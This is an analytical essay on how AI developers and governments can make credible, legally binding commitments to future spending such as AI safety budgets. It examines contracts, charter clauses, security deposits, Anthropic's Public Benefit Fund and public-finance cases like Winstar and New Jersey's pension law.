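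Recipients also weaken their bargaining position when they act on the promise. Once a university has built a laboratory that is useful only for the developer's projects, the developer can offer less than it promised. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights* (FREE Policy Briefs, 2022) treats a dispute over Sakhalin-II, an oil and gas project in Russia, as a textbook case. Thomas and Worrall cite evidence that chemical and petrochemical companies protected themselves by investing in stages, so that they had something new to offer when a government pressed them, even though this was not the best plan on engineering or economic grounds. A university could likewise build and hire in stages as the money arrives. This would be less efficient, and a back-loaded schedule would delay most of the building.

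Withdrawing all cooperation after a small breach can backfire. In 1962 the US Congress passed the Hickenlooper Amendment, which required the president to suspend aid to governments that took American property and did not meet their obligations within six months. The United States invoked it once, in 1963, against Sri Lanka, which had nationalised facilities belonging to three oil companies. According to Thomas and Worrall, the Sri Lankan government then nationalised virtually all the other petroleum marketing facilities, since it had already lost the aid. A developer that would lose its whole reputation by cutting its safety share from 20% to 18% might also as well cut the share to 5%. A penalty that rises with the shortfall would give it a reason not to cut further.

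### How large is the reputational penalty?

The running example has no fines and no security, so the promise depends on reputation and cooperation. Losing a reputation can be expensive. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) studied share prices after British financial regulators penalised companies between 2001 and early 2011. Such losses are usually hard to measure because news of an investigation comes out over several years. But British regulators then made a single announcement, after establishing the misconduct and setting the penalty, and private lawsuits almost never followed. On average, the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine.

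That result holds only where the misconduct hurt the company's customers or investors. When it hurt people who did not trade with the company, such as the victims of money laundering, share prices did not react. This is a problem for safety pledges, because most of the people whom AI safety work protects have no dealings with the developer. Breaking a pledge would probably hurt the developer more if large customers had chosen it, or staff it depended on had joined it, for its safety record. A column about the study for VoxEU, an economics website, concludes that regulators should set much higher penalties where third parties are the victims.

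### What happened to emissions targets for 2020

Corporate climate targets are a more direct test because they are also voluntary promises about a distant date. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had set a target to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020 and reported it to CDP, which collects environmental disclosures. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of either the company's direct emissions or the emissions from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

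| Outcome | Companies | Share | Companies with media coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 |

A target counted as disappeared if the company still reported to CDP but had stopped reporting on that target before its outcome was known. Some of these companies had replaced the target with a more ambitious one for a later year. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, whose 2020 financial statements did not mention its 2020 target but contained new targets for 2025 and 2045. Other companies may have dropped a target they expected to miss. Jiang and colleagues could calculate the outcome for disappeared targets stated as an absolute cut, and 63% of these would have failed. The pandemic explains few of the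 disappearances, since only 15% of them came in 2020.

Most of the companies that failed did not say so publicly. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of them, and 26 of these acknowledged the failure. The twelve companies that issued press releases about their results had all succeeded. The news covered three failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and the companies had admitted all three.

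Jiang and colleagues also found no significant movement in share prices or trading volume around the dates when the results came out for companies that missed their targets. Nor did they find a significant change in shareholder proposals, media sentiment or environmental ratings, compared with companies that succeeded. Further tests suggested that neither the pandemic nor the ambition of the targets explained the lack of reaction. The one exception was a lower environmental score from the rating firm MSCI for companies that missed an unambitious target. Announcing a target, by contrast, had brought better media sentiment and higher environmental ratings, though no rise in the share price. A company could therefore benefit from announcing a target and face almost no penalty for missing it.

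Missing a target may do a company more harm when the press reports it. After headlines reported their missed targets, Kraft Heinz's shares fell by 5.8% and FedEx's by 4.2% over about two weeks, relative to what market movements would predict. Both companies also received environmental shareholder proposals the following year. These are only two cases, and other news may have moved the shares. A fall of 4.2% would cost a company worth $360 billion about $15.2 billion, which is the example developer's gain from default in year three. If the chance of coverage were 3 in 88, as it was for the failed targets, the expected loss would match that gain only for a company worth over $10 trillion. Journalists follow the leading AI developers much more closely than they follow most emissions targets, so the chance of coverage would be higher, especially if the developer had published a figure that anyone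 could check.

By their own reports, 61% of the companies in the study reached their targets, so the study doesn't show that companies always break promises when nobody punishes them. Companies that set 2020 targets also already had better environmental records than others reporting to CDP. Success was most common in industries with relatively low emissions, such as health care and finance, and least common in materials and energy. The keep-or-default condition predicts this pattern when the penalty for default is close to zero, because companies then keep mainly the promises that cost little, unlike the last two payments in the running example.

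Tonello (2026), in *Emission Impossible*, reports that 84% of S&P 500 companies still disclosed a climate target in 2025, and that many of these targets are at risk.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer that spends a quarter of its research budget on safety has less left for competing, and it may fear that rivals who promised nothing will overtake it. Their progress can become a reason to abandon the promise, even if the promise doesn't mention them. Under its safety policy, Anthropic has taken competitors' positions into account since February 2026, when it withdrew its pledge to pause. One remedy is for a developer to promise to spend the money only as long as its rivals do too.

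Making each developer's payments conditional on the others' can add a large amount to $K_t$, the cooperation a developer loses by defaulting. Suppose five developers sign the same schedule, and every dollar one of them spends on safety is worth 20 cents to each of the five, because an accident at one would hurt them all. If the other four would keep paying regardless, a developer that defaults saves a dollar and loses 20 cents. If its default would end everyone's payments, it saves a dollar and loses five times 20 cents, so it breaks even. With $n$ developers, a dollar of safety spending has to be worth only $1/n$ of a dollar to each of them to break even, whereas a developer paying alone would need it to be worth a full dollar.

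The same reasoning appears in research on climate treaties. Karp (2018) explains that countries may remain in a large agreement if they are patient and believe that if they left, it would collapse into one with few members.

But the threat of collapse is hard to believe when the agreement is valuable. If each dollar of safety spending were worth 30 cents to every developer, a group of five could lose one member and the other four would still each get $1.20 in benefits for every dollar they paid. They would rather continue than carry out the threat. A developer that expects this can stop paying and still benefit from the others' payments. The threat works best when the group is only just large enough to be worthwhile, but then one departure for any reason ends all the payments. Thomas and Worrall note a similar weakness in their own model, where the two sides might renegotiate after a breach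 instead of ending the relationship.

Conditional promises also require developers to verify one another's spending. If each company defines safety for itself, any of them can count ordinary work as safety spending. A company that wants to stop paying can also accuse a rival of falling short, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether the accusation is true.

### Changes of leadership

The condition treats the payer as a single decision-maker, but the gains and losses from default may change when a new chief executive takes over. If the new leader would spend nothing on safety without the promise, instead of 5% of the budget, the gain from default in year three rises from $15.2 billion to $20.0 billion. The new leader may also lose less personal credibility by defaulting, since they can blame the promise on a predecessor.

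Expropriations offer some evidence. Thomas and Worrall describe many of them as primarily political acts that followed a change of regime, as in Cuba in 1959–60 and Chile in 1971–72, or independence, as in Angola in 1975. But governments in 76 developing countries forced at least 1,535 foreign firms to give up ownership between 1960 and 1976, and only a small minority of those countries carried out mass seizures driven by ideology. Thomas and Worrall think many of the other expropriations had largely economic causes, though they concede that political and economic causes are hard to separate in practice.

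Steep schedules also make it easy for a leader to keep a promise while leaving most of the cost to a successor. A chief executive who signs the rising schedule and leaves after three years can truthfully claim to have met every payment, but will have spent $3.0 billion more than the company would have spent anyway, leaving the other $15.2 billion to the next chief executive.

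## How a company can bind itself

If a chief executive inherits $15.2 billion of extra payments and the company stops paying, the consequences depend on the legal form of the promise. The table lists six forms, from easiest to hardest to undo. The order is approximate, because a careful contract can be harder to undo than a vague charter clause.

| Device | Who can enforce it | What default costs | Usual way out |
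|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Regulators or investors, if it was misleading | Reputation, occasionally a fine | A new statement, or silence |
| Board policy | The board | Reputation | A board vote to amend it |
| Contract with an outside party | The other party | The sum owed, or damages | Waiver, a narrow reading of the terms, sale of the business, insolvency |
| Charter provision | Shareholders | A court order against the company | A shareholder vote, or a merger |
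| Security | Whoever has the claim on the asset | The asset | Letting the security fall short of the debt |
| Outright transfer | The recipient and, for a charity, the state | Nothing more, since the asset has gone | Control of the recipient |

### Statements and policies

The developer in the running example has only made a public statement. Securities and consumer-protection laws punish companies for misleading people, so a developer that never meant to pay could face a regulator or a shareholder lawsuit. But a developer that meant its promise and later changed its mind has usually not misled anyone. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus. The motto did not bind Google, and critics accuse the company of abandoning it.

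A board policy can specify spending amounts, deadlines and the managers responsible. Staff can cite it in a budget dispute, and a chief executive who ignores it is disobeying the board. But the board can rewrite the policy, including its spending schedule, at its next meeting. Anthropic made this kind of revision when it withdrew its pledge to pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the withdrawal as necessary for flexibility, according to thezvi, who writes a newsletter on AI.

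### When a promised gift is enforceable

A contract gives an outside party the right to sue. In US law, a promise normally becomes a contract only if the person making it gets something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. A developer that promises a university $10 million a year in return for research has a contract, but one that simply promises to donate the money may not. Courts can still enforce a promise to donate if the recipient reasonably relied on it, for instance by starting construction, and would otherwise suffer an injustice.

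Courts have stretched both ideas for gifts to charities. In *Allegheny College v. National Chautauqua County Bank* (1927), a donor had promised a college $5,000, payable after her death, for a scholarship fund in her name. She paid $1,000 early, then withdrew the promise. New York's highest court made her estate pay the rest. Judge Cardozo reasoned that the college took on a duty to maintain the memorial fund when it accepted the first payment, and that this duty was consideration.

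The Iowa Supreme Court went further in *Salsbury v. Northwestern Bell Telephone* (1974). The telephone company had promised in writing to give a new college $15,000 in instalments over three years, but it refused to pay after the college failed. The court enforced the pledge without requiring consideration or reliance, reasoning that charitable pledges serve the public. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, takes the same position.

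Many states have not followed Iowa. In a 1979 case about a $200,000 pledge to the United Jewish Appeal, Maryland's highest court declined to adopt the Restatement's rule and released the donor's estate from the unpaid part. In *Congregation Kadimah Toras-Moshe v. DeLeo* (1989), a dying man had orally promised $25,000 to a synagogue, which planned to spend it on a library. The Massachusetts court held that putting the money in the synagogue's budget did not, alone, count as relying on the promise.

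A developer that wants to be bound should therefore ask for something in return, such as research reports or an institute named after it, and put in writing that the recipient will rely on the promise when it hires and builds. The developer also needs to name a recipient, because a promise to spend 25% of the R&D budget on "safety" gives no particular person a right to the money. Even Iowa's rule would probably not make such a promise enforceable.

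Paying an outside body also gives a court an easier remedy. If the developer owes a university $50 million, the court can order it to pay. If the developer has instead promised the university that it will spend $12.7 billion on the developer's own safety staff, and then spends less, the university would struggle to prove what it lost, and judges are reluctant to supervise a company's research. The parties could agree in advance on a sum due for each breach, but US courts enforce such a sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss and not a penalty.

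A recipient that hopes for future grants can also waive its rights under the contract, as Schelling's argument predicts. If the developer merges into another company, the combined company normally inherits the debt, but a buyer that takes only the models, chips and staff may leave the debt with a company that has little left to pay it. A contract can guard against this by making all the remaining payments due if the developer sells its main assets. It protects the recipient much less if the developer becomes insolvent, because a recipient without collateral then has to share whatever remains with the other creditors.

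### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2020) proposes a contract in which an AI company commits in advance to donate a share of its profits if it becomes richer than any company in history. The share rises as profits grow relative to world output. In the paper's illustrative schedule, the company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that.

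If world output were $110 trillion, a company with profits of $2.2 trillion, or 2% of the total, would owe about $230 billion for the year, nearly all of it from the 20% band. For a company that sees a one-in-a-hundred chance of such profits when it signs, the expected cost is about $2.3 billion a year. Because the clause is so cheap to sign, O'Keefe and colleagues think companies might do so for the goodwill of governments, employees and the public. But the clause is also an extreme example of a back-loaded promise, because once the profits arrive, the yearly cost is a hundred times the expected cost at signing, and the company has already received much of the goodwill.

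A common objection is that no court would enforce the commitment. A promise to give money away may lack consideration, but drafters can address this by having the recipient take on duties in return or by having several developers exchange promises. Shareholders might also argue that directors had no right to make the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, would probably allow it, because courts there defer to directors who see a long-term benefit to the company in a donation.

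A stronger version of the objection is that a company earning 2% of world output could outspend any recipient on lawyers, move its operations abroad or lobby to change the law. One reply is that governments would have their own reasons to help enforce the Windfall Clause against a company that powerful. The company could also hand over shares or other assets when it signs, so that nobody has to collect later. No legal device, whether a tax or the Windfall Clause, will bind a company strong enough to defy courts and governments.

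A company can also escape a profit-based commitment less visibly, through the definition of profit. A developer that spends all its revenue on computing capacity has no profits to share, however large it becomes. Accounting rules can also make reported profit differ from cash flow. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 but reported a loss of about $80 billion, mostly because its rising share price increased the value of notes that convert into shares. Under a clause based on net profit, that half-year of rapid success would have counted as a large loss.

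### Charter provisions

A company's charter overrides its board's policies, and in Delaware changing it normally requires approval from both the board and a majority of shareholder votes. Few charters contain provisions on spending. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, describes a more general provision. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

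Only shareholders, not the people whom AI safety work protects, can sue directors for failing to strike this balance. Delaware requires them to hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A shareholder who did sue would struggle to show that spending 5% of the R&D budget on safety was unbalanced and spending 25% was not. Experts quoted by Boston 25 News say that Anthropic's arrangements give it wide leeway to judge its own benefit to society. A charter clause that set a minimum percentage of R&D spending for safety would be much easier to enforce.

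How well such a clause held would depend on who controls the votes. At Anthropic, the independent Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of directors, while a company belonging to the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Under Delaware's usual rule, removing a spending clause would therefore need support from both the trust's directors and the founders. That would make the clause hard to remove, but thezvi reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that even if someone outside the mission acquired the trust's special stock, directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit.

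A merger can remove a charter clause without a direct vote to repeal it. In the 1990s, Avatex tried to remove its preferred shareholders' rights by merging into an empty subsidiary, Xetava, whose charter did not contain them. The Delaware Supreme Court held in 1998 that the preferred shareholders were entitled to a separate vote, because the charter protected them against changes "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Nine years earlier, Delaware's courts had denied a similar vote to shareholders of Warner Communications, whose charter lacked those words.

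### Security

Security is money or assets that the payer places out of its control and loses if it defaults. It does not depend on the payer's reputation, and if the parties set it up properly, it survives the payer's insolvency.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, BP agreed with the White House to put $20 billion into a trust for claims. It would pay $3 billion in the third quarter of that year, $2 billion in the fourth, and $1.25 billion a quarter until the end of 2013. Independent trustees held the money. As security for the unpaid part, BP set aside American assets worth $20 billion, which were rights to income from its oil and gas fields in the Gulf of Mexico, and planned to reduce them as it paid. It finished paying a year early, helped by settlements from its business partners.

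BP could afford the payments and was under intense political pressure, so it might have paid without the security. But some investors feared that summer it would go bankrupt, and the trust meant that people with claims did not have to rely on its survival.

The opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt shows what can happen when a company's promise to pay is not backed by collateral. It filed for bankruptcy in 2020 and emerged in June 2022, having promised $1.725 billion to trusts for opioid victims and governments. It paid $450 million at once and owed the rest in eight yearly instalments. When the first instalment of $200 million fell due in June 2023, the company postponed it. It then agreed with the main opioid trust to make a last payment of $250 million in place of everything it still owed, and in August it filed for bankruptcy again. The trusts received $700 million in total, or 41% of the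 original sum. Lenders with claims on the company's assets ranked ahead of the trusts and took over most of its shares.

The trusts accepted a cut to the payments Mallinckrodt had promised because the alternative might have been worse. They did so even though a court had approved the promise, they had lawyers, and the schedule was not back-loaded. An AI developer that borrows heavily to build data centres could leave a safety fund in the same position, with lenders paid first.

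Paying to dismantle a nuclear reactor is a closer parallel to funding a rising safety budget. A reactor earns money for decades, and its owner has to dismantle it after the income stops. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore requires owners to show that the money will be available. They can pay in advance, build up a fund over time, or provide a guarantee such as a surety bond. Owners must keep any fund in a trust outside their control.

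The required amount also rises by formula. For the largest pressurised-water reactors, the minimum is $105 million in 1986 dollars, multiplied by

$$0.65\,L+0.13\,E+0.22\,B,$$

where $L$, $E$ and $B$ measure how much the costs of labour, energy and waste burial have risen since then. Owners report on their funds at least every two years, so the NRC can see a shortfall long before the reactor closes. A sale doesn't free the owner from the obligation either, because the NRC must approve any transfer of the licence and checks the buyer's funding first.

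### How much security the running example needs

Suppose defaulting would cost the example developer $5 billion in reputation, penalties and lost cooperation. To make keeping the promise worthwhile, the security has to cover the rest of what the developer would gain by defaulting.

| Year | Security needed, rising schedule ($bn) | Security needed, level 18.8% ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 9.1 |
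| 2 | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 10.2 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 9.3 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 2.0 |

Under the level schedule, the developer can take back part of its deposit every year, as BP planned to do with its oil rights. Under the rising schedule, the requirement grows until year three. If the first $8.3 billion earns 4% a year, it will be $1.0 billion below the requirement in year two.

The contract could require the developer to make up the difference, but the developer would rather default, because by then stopping would save it $14.6 billion and cost it $13.6 billion, including the deposit. So the developer has to deposit the extra money at the start, which brings the first deposit to about $9.5 billion, almost as much as its R&D budget for the year. Nuclear plant owners add to their funds gradually, but a regulator can act against their licences if they don't.

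Few developers would lock up that much cash. A bank guarantee would tie up less of it, though the bank would charge for the risk and might want collateral. The developer could also pledge its own shares. These would probably gain value when the R&D budget grows faster than expected, which is when the developer would gain most from defaulting, so they are good collateral against opportunistic default. They are poor collateral if the developer is failing, because they lose value along with the company, whereas BP's oil fields would have kept producing under any owner.

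The terms also have to specify who declares a default and who receives the forfeited assets. The developer loses nothing if the assets go to one of its affiliates, but an independent safety charity that stands to receive them has a reason to enforce the agreement.

### Giving the assets away

A developer can rule out default by handing over the money in advance. It could give an independent foundation enough today to cover the extra payments in the running example, and the foundation could spend it according to the rising schedule. At a 10% return, that would take $13.3 billion. Under the deposit arrangement, the first deposit would be about $9.5 billion, and the developer would get it back if it kept its promise.

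A fast-growing company can give shares more easily than cash. The gift also gains value as the company does, without anyone having to approve an increase. Creditors can sometimes undo a gift. Under US bankruptcy law, for example, they can recover one made in the two years before the filing if the company was already insolvent. Otherwise, the main risk is that the donor still controls the recipient. A separate charity, such as the OpenAI Foundation, has directors with duties to its charitable purpose, and state attorneys general can sue if the directors misuse its assets.

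### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (October 18, 2026) announced a new fund. Subject to shareholder approval, the company would commit 5% of its shares to the fund, then add 2% "at the board's discretion" for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* noted that the company had not yet disclosed the baseline.

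The final prospectus of November 19 filled in most of the terms. According to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026), a Japanese news report on the prospectus, Anthropic has already contributed 846,840,960 non-voting shares. They were worth about $70 billion at the $83 offering price Anthropic (2026) set the day before. Because the transfer is complete, the shareholder-approval condition no longer applies to the first 5%.

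The offering price is also the baseline for the share-price thresholds. The first threshold is $124.50, and each later one is 50% above the last, so the second is $186.75. Before a contribution, the closing price must have been above the threshold on at least 90 of the latest 120 trading days and must have averaged above it over the last ten days. A brief spike would not be enough, and the first addition could hardly come before April 2027. If the price rose tenfold, it would pass five thresholds, and the fund could have received up to 15% of the company in total.

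The price test limits when the board may contribute shares, but nothing requires a contribution when the price passes a threshold. The board has approved the framework, but 日本時事新聞 reports that the board will decide each time whether to add shares, and 2% is a maximum. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the common practice of granting executives more stock as a company grows. An executive with such a contract can usually sue for the stock after meeting the target, but nobody seems to have a similar claim on behalf of the fund.

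The first 5% is less firmly committed than a gift to an outside charity. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. As long as the fund keeps the shares, Anthropic's other shareholders still indirectly own what they owned before. They give something up only when the fund gives away shares or money. An owner can ordinarily take assets back from such a subsidiary unless its governing documents forbid it. For now, Anthropic's board decides on all payments. Once the board approves rules for the fund, control will pass to three Anthropic co-founders (Dario Amodei, company president Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark) and Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

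Anthropic says it chose this form over a tax-exempt charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving. That flexibility could be useful if, for example, the fund wants to pay people who lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, recommended "giving the shares directly to the public", according to The Straits Times. That would be much harder to undo. Anthropic promises more detail on governance in the coming months.

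The fund's announced terms also reserve no share for safety research, though the fund could pay for such research outside the company. Anthropic lists safety research among the work it does inside the company, because that research has commercial as well as public value, and describes the fund as a way to do other things, such as making large donations to nonprofits.

Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to public purposes, counting its founders' pledges and a programme that matches employees' donations, but not any later additions to the fund. The table compares the parts, using the offering price for all but the first step.

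| Part | Shares | Value ($bn) | What holds Anthropic or the donor to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contribution to the fund | 847 million | 70 | Already transferred, but to a company Anthropic owns |
| First additional step | Up to about 339 million | 42, at $124.50 a share | Nothing; the board decides |
| Co-founders' 80% pledges | About 1.36 billion | 113 | Nothing legally binding |
| Company match for employees | Over 550 million reserved | 46 | Programme terms, if employees donate |

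The founders' pledges are the largest part. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the seven co-founders' holdings, which total 1.70 billion shares including some options, or about 10% of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80%. But according to the prospectus, the pledges are voluntary and revocable, and their timing, amount and recipients may change with the founders' circumstances, their taxes and the market. So about two-fifths of the 20% depends on the intentions of seven people. Some of the charity cases might help a named recipient that had relied on a specific promise, but a court could enforce very little of a general intention to give that was announced as revocable.

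The matching programme looks more like a contract, because an employee pledges shares and the company promises to add to them. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that about half of employees take part. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving staff give and one for each that newer staff give, according to UA.News' *IPO компанії Anthropic може спрямувати на благодійність до $156 млрд*, a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's reporting. The programme cost the company $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 6% of its operating expenses, and the company has issued more than 58 million matching shares this year.

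The total still depends on whether employees follow through and on the share price when they do. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good. Some of it may first sit in donor-advised funds, accounts from which a sponsoring charity makes grants on the donor's advice. In the United States, donors cannot take back shares they put into such an account, but there is no general deadline for granting the money to other charities.

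## How a government can bind its successors

A law that commits money five years ahead is less secure than a contract, which a company can expect a court to enforce, because the next legislature can normally repeal the law by a simple majority. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) notes that the US Supreme Court treats this rule as a constitutional axiom, and argues that the rule should be dropped.

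The rule can hurt people who rely on a promise, as a case from Ohio shows. In 1846 the state legislature made the town of Canfield the "permanently established" seat of Mahoning County, on condition that its citizens provide land and money for public buildings. They did so, but a later legislature moved the seat to Youngstown. In 1879 the Supreme Court held in *Newton v. Commissioners* that the legislature was free to do this. A university that builds a laboratory because a government has promised to fund it is in much the same position as Canfield's citizens.

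### From authorisation to payment

Suppose Congress creates an AI safety research programme and authorises $100 million for its first year, $200 million for its second and $400 million for its third. The money must still come from yearly appropriations bills, which the House, the Senate and the president must all accept. If the third year's bill provides $150 million, the agency can sign grants and contracts for only that much, a step budget officials call obligation. The Treasury pays later, as the recipients do the work. With ordinary one-year money, the agency must sign by September 30 and then has five more years to make the payments.

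If a research group hires staff because it expects $400 million and Congress appropriates only $150 million, the group has no claim to the rest, and nobody has broken the law. A president can also withhold money that Congress has appropriated. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the Trump administration withhold about $4 billion of foreign aid until the permission to spend it expired.

A schedule of rising payments is easy to stop if it depends on annual appropriations, because the House, the Senate and the president must all agree to each payment and any one of them can block it. In the best-protected public programmes, payments continue unless all three agree to end them.

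### Devices that are harder to undo

| Device | How a later government can stop the money | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-year authorisation | Appropriate less | Lobby |
| Mandatory spending | Pass a new law | Sue for sums already due |
| Advance appropriation | Pass a law cancelling it before the agency signs contracts | Lobby |
| Dedicated fund | Leave the money in the fund, or repeal the tax that fills it | Usually lobby |
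| Constitutional floor | Amend the constitution, or use a suspension clause | Sue, in some countries |
| Contract | Terminate or break it | Sue for damages |
| Treaty | Withdraw, or fail to pay | Rely on other governments to object |

Mandatory spending, such as Social Security pensions, is money that a standing law directs the government to pay without yearly approval. To stop it, Congress must pass a new law. That usually takes 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, although a budget procedure called reconciliation allows a simple majority to cut many programmes (not Social Security). The 2010 Affordable Care Act set up a public health fund whose mandatory spending was due to rise from $500 million in its first year to $2 billion a year from 2015. In 2012 Congress took $6.25 billion out of the later years to help pay doctors who treat Medicare patients, and President Obama, who had signed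 the original schedule, signed the cut.

An advance appropriation provides money now for a later budget year. Congress funded the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years ahead, partly to protect broadcasters from political pressure. In July 2025 it cancelled about $1.1 billion that it had provided for fiscal 2026 and 2027. The president had requested the cancellation under a law that limits debate on such requests, so the Senate could pass it by simple majority. The corporation soon announced that it would close. Funding two years ahead did not protect broadcasters once both chambers and the president wanted to cut the money.

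A constitution can require a minimum level of spending, and changing it usually takes more than a simple majority. California voters set a minimum for schools and community colleges in 1988. The legislature can suspend it for a year with a two-thirds vote in each house, and did so for 2004–05 and 2010–11. Brazil's constitution reserved 18% of federal tax revenue for education. Amending it takes three-fifths of each chamber in two rounds of voting, and in 2016 Congress passed an amendment that tied the minimum to inflation instead. Despite the larger majorities required, legislators suspended or weakened both minimums when the government was short of money.

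A treaty adds an obligation to other countries, but the legislature may still not appropriate the money. The United Nations Charter requires members to pay yearly dues. Congress withheld part of the American share in the 1980s and 1990s, and by the UN's count the debt passed $1 billion. In American courts, a later statute overrides an earlier treaty, although the country remains in breach of international law. Under the Charter, a member that falls two years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly. The United States eventually paid most of the debt, in return for lower dues and other reforms.

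### Contracts: the Winstar case

Governments can bind themselves most firmly by contract, but if they break one, a court will usually award money and leave the new policy in place. In the 1980s, hundreds of American savings and loan associations failed. Regulators did not have enough money to pay off all the depositors, so they persuaded healthier institutions to take over failing ones. In return, regulators let the buyers count an accounting asset called goodwill towards the capital they had to hold. In 1989 Congress banned this. Several buyers no longer met the capital requirements, and regulators seized some of them.

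In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. The government had invoked the doctrine that it surrenders a sovereign power only in unmistakable terms. The lead opinion said the doctrine did not apply because the contracts left Congress free to change the rules and made the government bear the cost if Congress did so.

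The remedy was slow and uncertain. Glendale Federal, one of the three institutions in the case, won $909 million at trial in 1999. After an appeal, the award fell to $381 million.

Research contracts usually give their holders limited protection against cancellation. A standard clause lets a US federal agency end most contracts "for convenience". The agency pays for completed work and winding-down costs, but not for the profit the contractor would have made on the remaining work. Federal grants also have termination clauses, and agencies used them to end thousands of research grants in 2025. In two interim orders that year, the Supreme Court sent claims over cancelled grants to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally can't order an agency to restart a grant. A public body that wants to bind itself for five years therefore has to limit its own right to terminate and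 have legal authority to promise money for later years.

### A debt without an appropriation

The Affordable Care Act also created a debt that Congress then declined to fund. Insurers selling plans on new online exchanges did not know how sick their customers would be, so for the first three years, 2014 to 2016, a programme called risk corridors used a formula to share their gains and losses with the government. Insurers that did unexpectedly well had to pay the government, and the government had to pay those that did badly. Health Law Advisor points out that the Act used the words "shall pay" for both sides but provided no money for the government's payments and did not cap them.

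For 2014, insurers claimed $2.87 billion and the programme collected $362 million. Congress barred the health department from using its main operating funds to cover the gap, so insurers received about 13 cents for each dollar claimed. Over three years the unpaid total reached about $12 billion. The Department of Justice (2019) argued that these spending bans had replaced the original promise, so the government owed only what it had collected.

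The Supreme Court rejected this argument by 8 votes to 1 in *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020). Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Holds That the Federal Government Is Obligated to Pay* (2020) explains that Congress can create a legal duty to pay third parties without appropriating enough money to do so. *Supreme Court Rules in Favor of Health Plans*, by Crowell & Moring, which represented the lead insurer, adds that a missing appropriation stops the agency from paying but leaves the debt in place. Insurers could then collect from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation for court judgments against the United States, so Congress did not have to vote again. According to the Federalist Society, Justice Alito objected in his dissent that the majority had inferred a right to sue that Congress had not expressly granted.

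A legislature could fund safety research in the same way, by directing an agency to pay a fixed sum to any laboratory that meets published conditions. The government would then legally owe the money to laboratories that met them. But the ruling protects only sums that recipients have already earned. According to Gibson Dunn (2020), the Court found that Congress had failed to repeal the obligation effectively, which implies that clearer wording could have ended payments for later years. The money also came too late for some insurers, including Land of Lincoln, a company in the case that had gone into liquidation in 2016.

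### New Jersey's promise to pay by sevenths

New Jersey owed its pension funds far more than it was paying in. The full yearly contribution covered the benefits employees earned that year and an instalment on the shortfall from earlier years. A 2010 law let the state phase in the full amount, adding one-seventh each year. A 2011 law, Chapter 78, gave every member of the pension systems a "contractual right" to these contributions and made any missed payment a violation of that right. It also required employees to pay more and suspended cost-of-living increases for retirees.

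| Fiscal year | Share due | Amount due ($bn) | Amount paid ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1/7 | | In full |
| 2013 | 2/7 | | In full |
| 2014 | 3/7 | 1.582 | 0.696 |
| 2015 | 4/7 | 2.25 | 0.681 |
| 2016 | 5/7 | | |
| 2017 | 6/7 | | |
| 2018 | 7/7 | | |

The state kept up for two years. In May 2014, Governor Chris Christie cited a severe revenue shortfall and cut that year's payment by $886 million. The reduced payment covered the benefits employees were earning but none of the old debt. For 2015 the legislature voted the full $2.25 billion, partly financed by new taxes on businesses and high earners. Christie vetoed the taxes and $1.57 billion of the pension payment, and the legislature did not override him.

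The employees' unions sued and won in the trial court, but lost by 5 votes to 2 in the New Jersey Supreme Court in *Burgos v. State of New Jersey* (2015). The majority called the employees' position morally "unassailable" and had no doubt that the legislature had meant to create a contract, but ruled that the legislature lacked the power to do so. The state constitution requires voters' approval for debts or liabilities above 1% of the year's appropriations. With a budget of about $33 billion, the limit was roughly $330 million, and the 2015 pension payment alone was almost seven times that.

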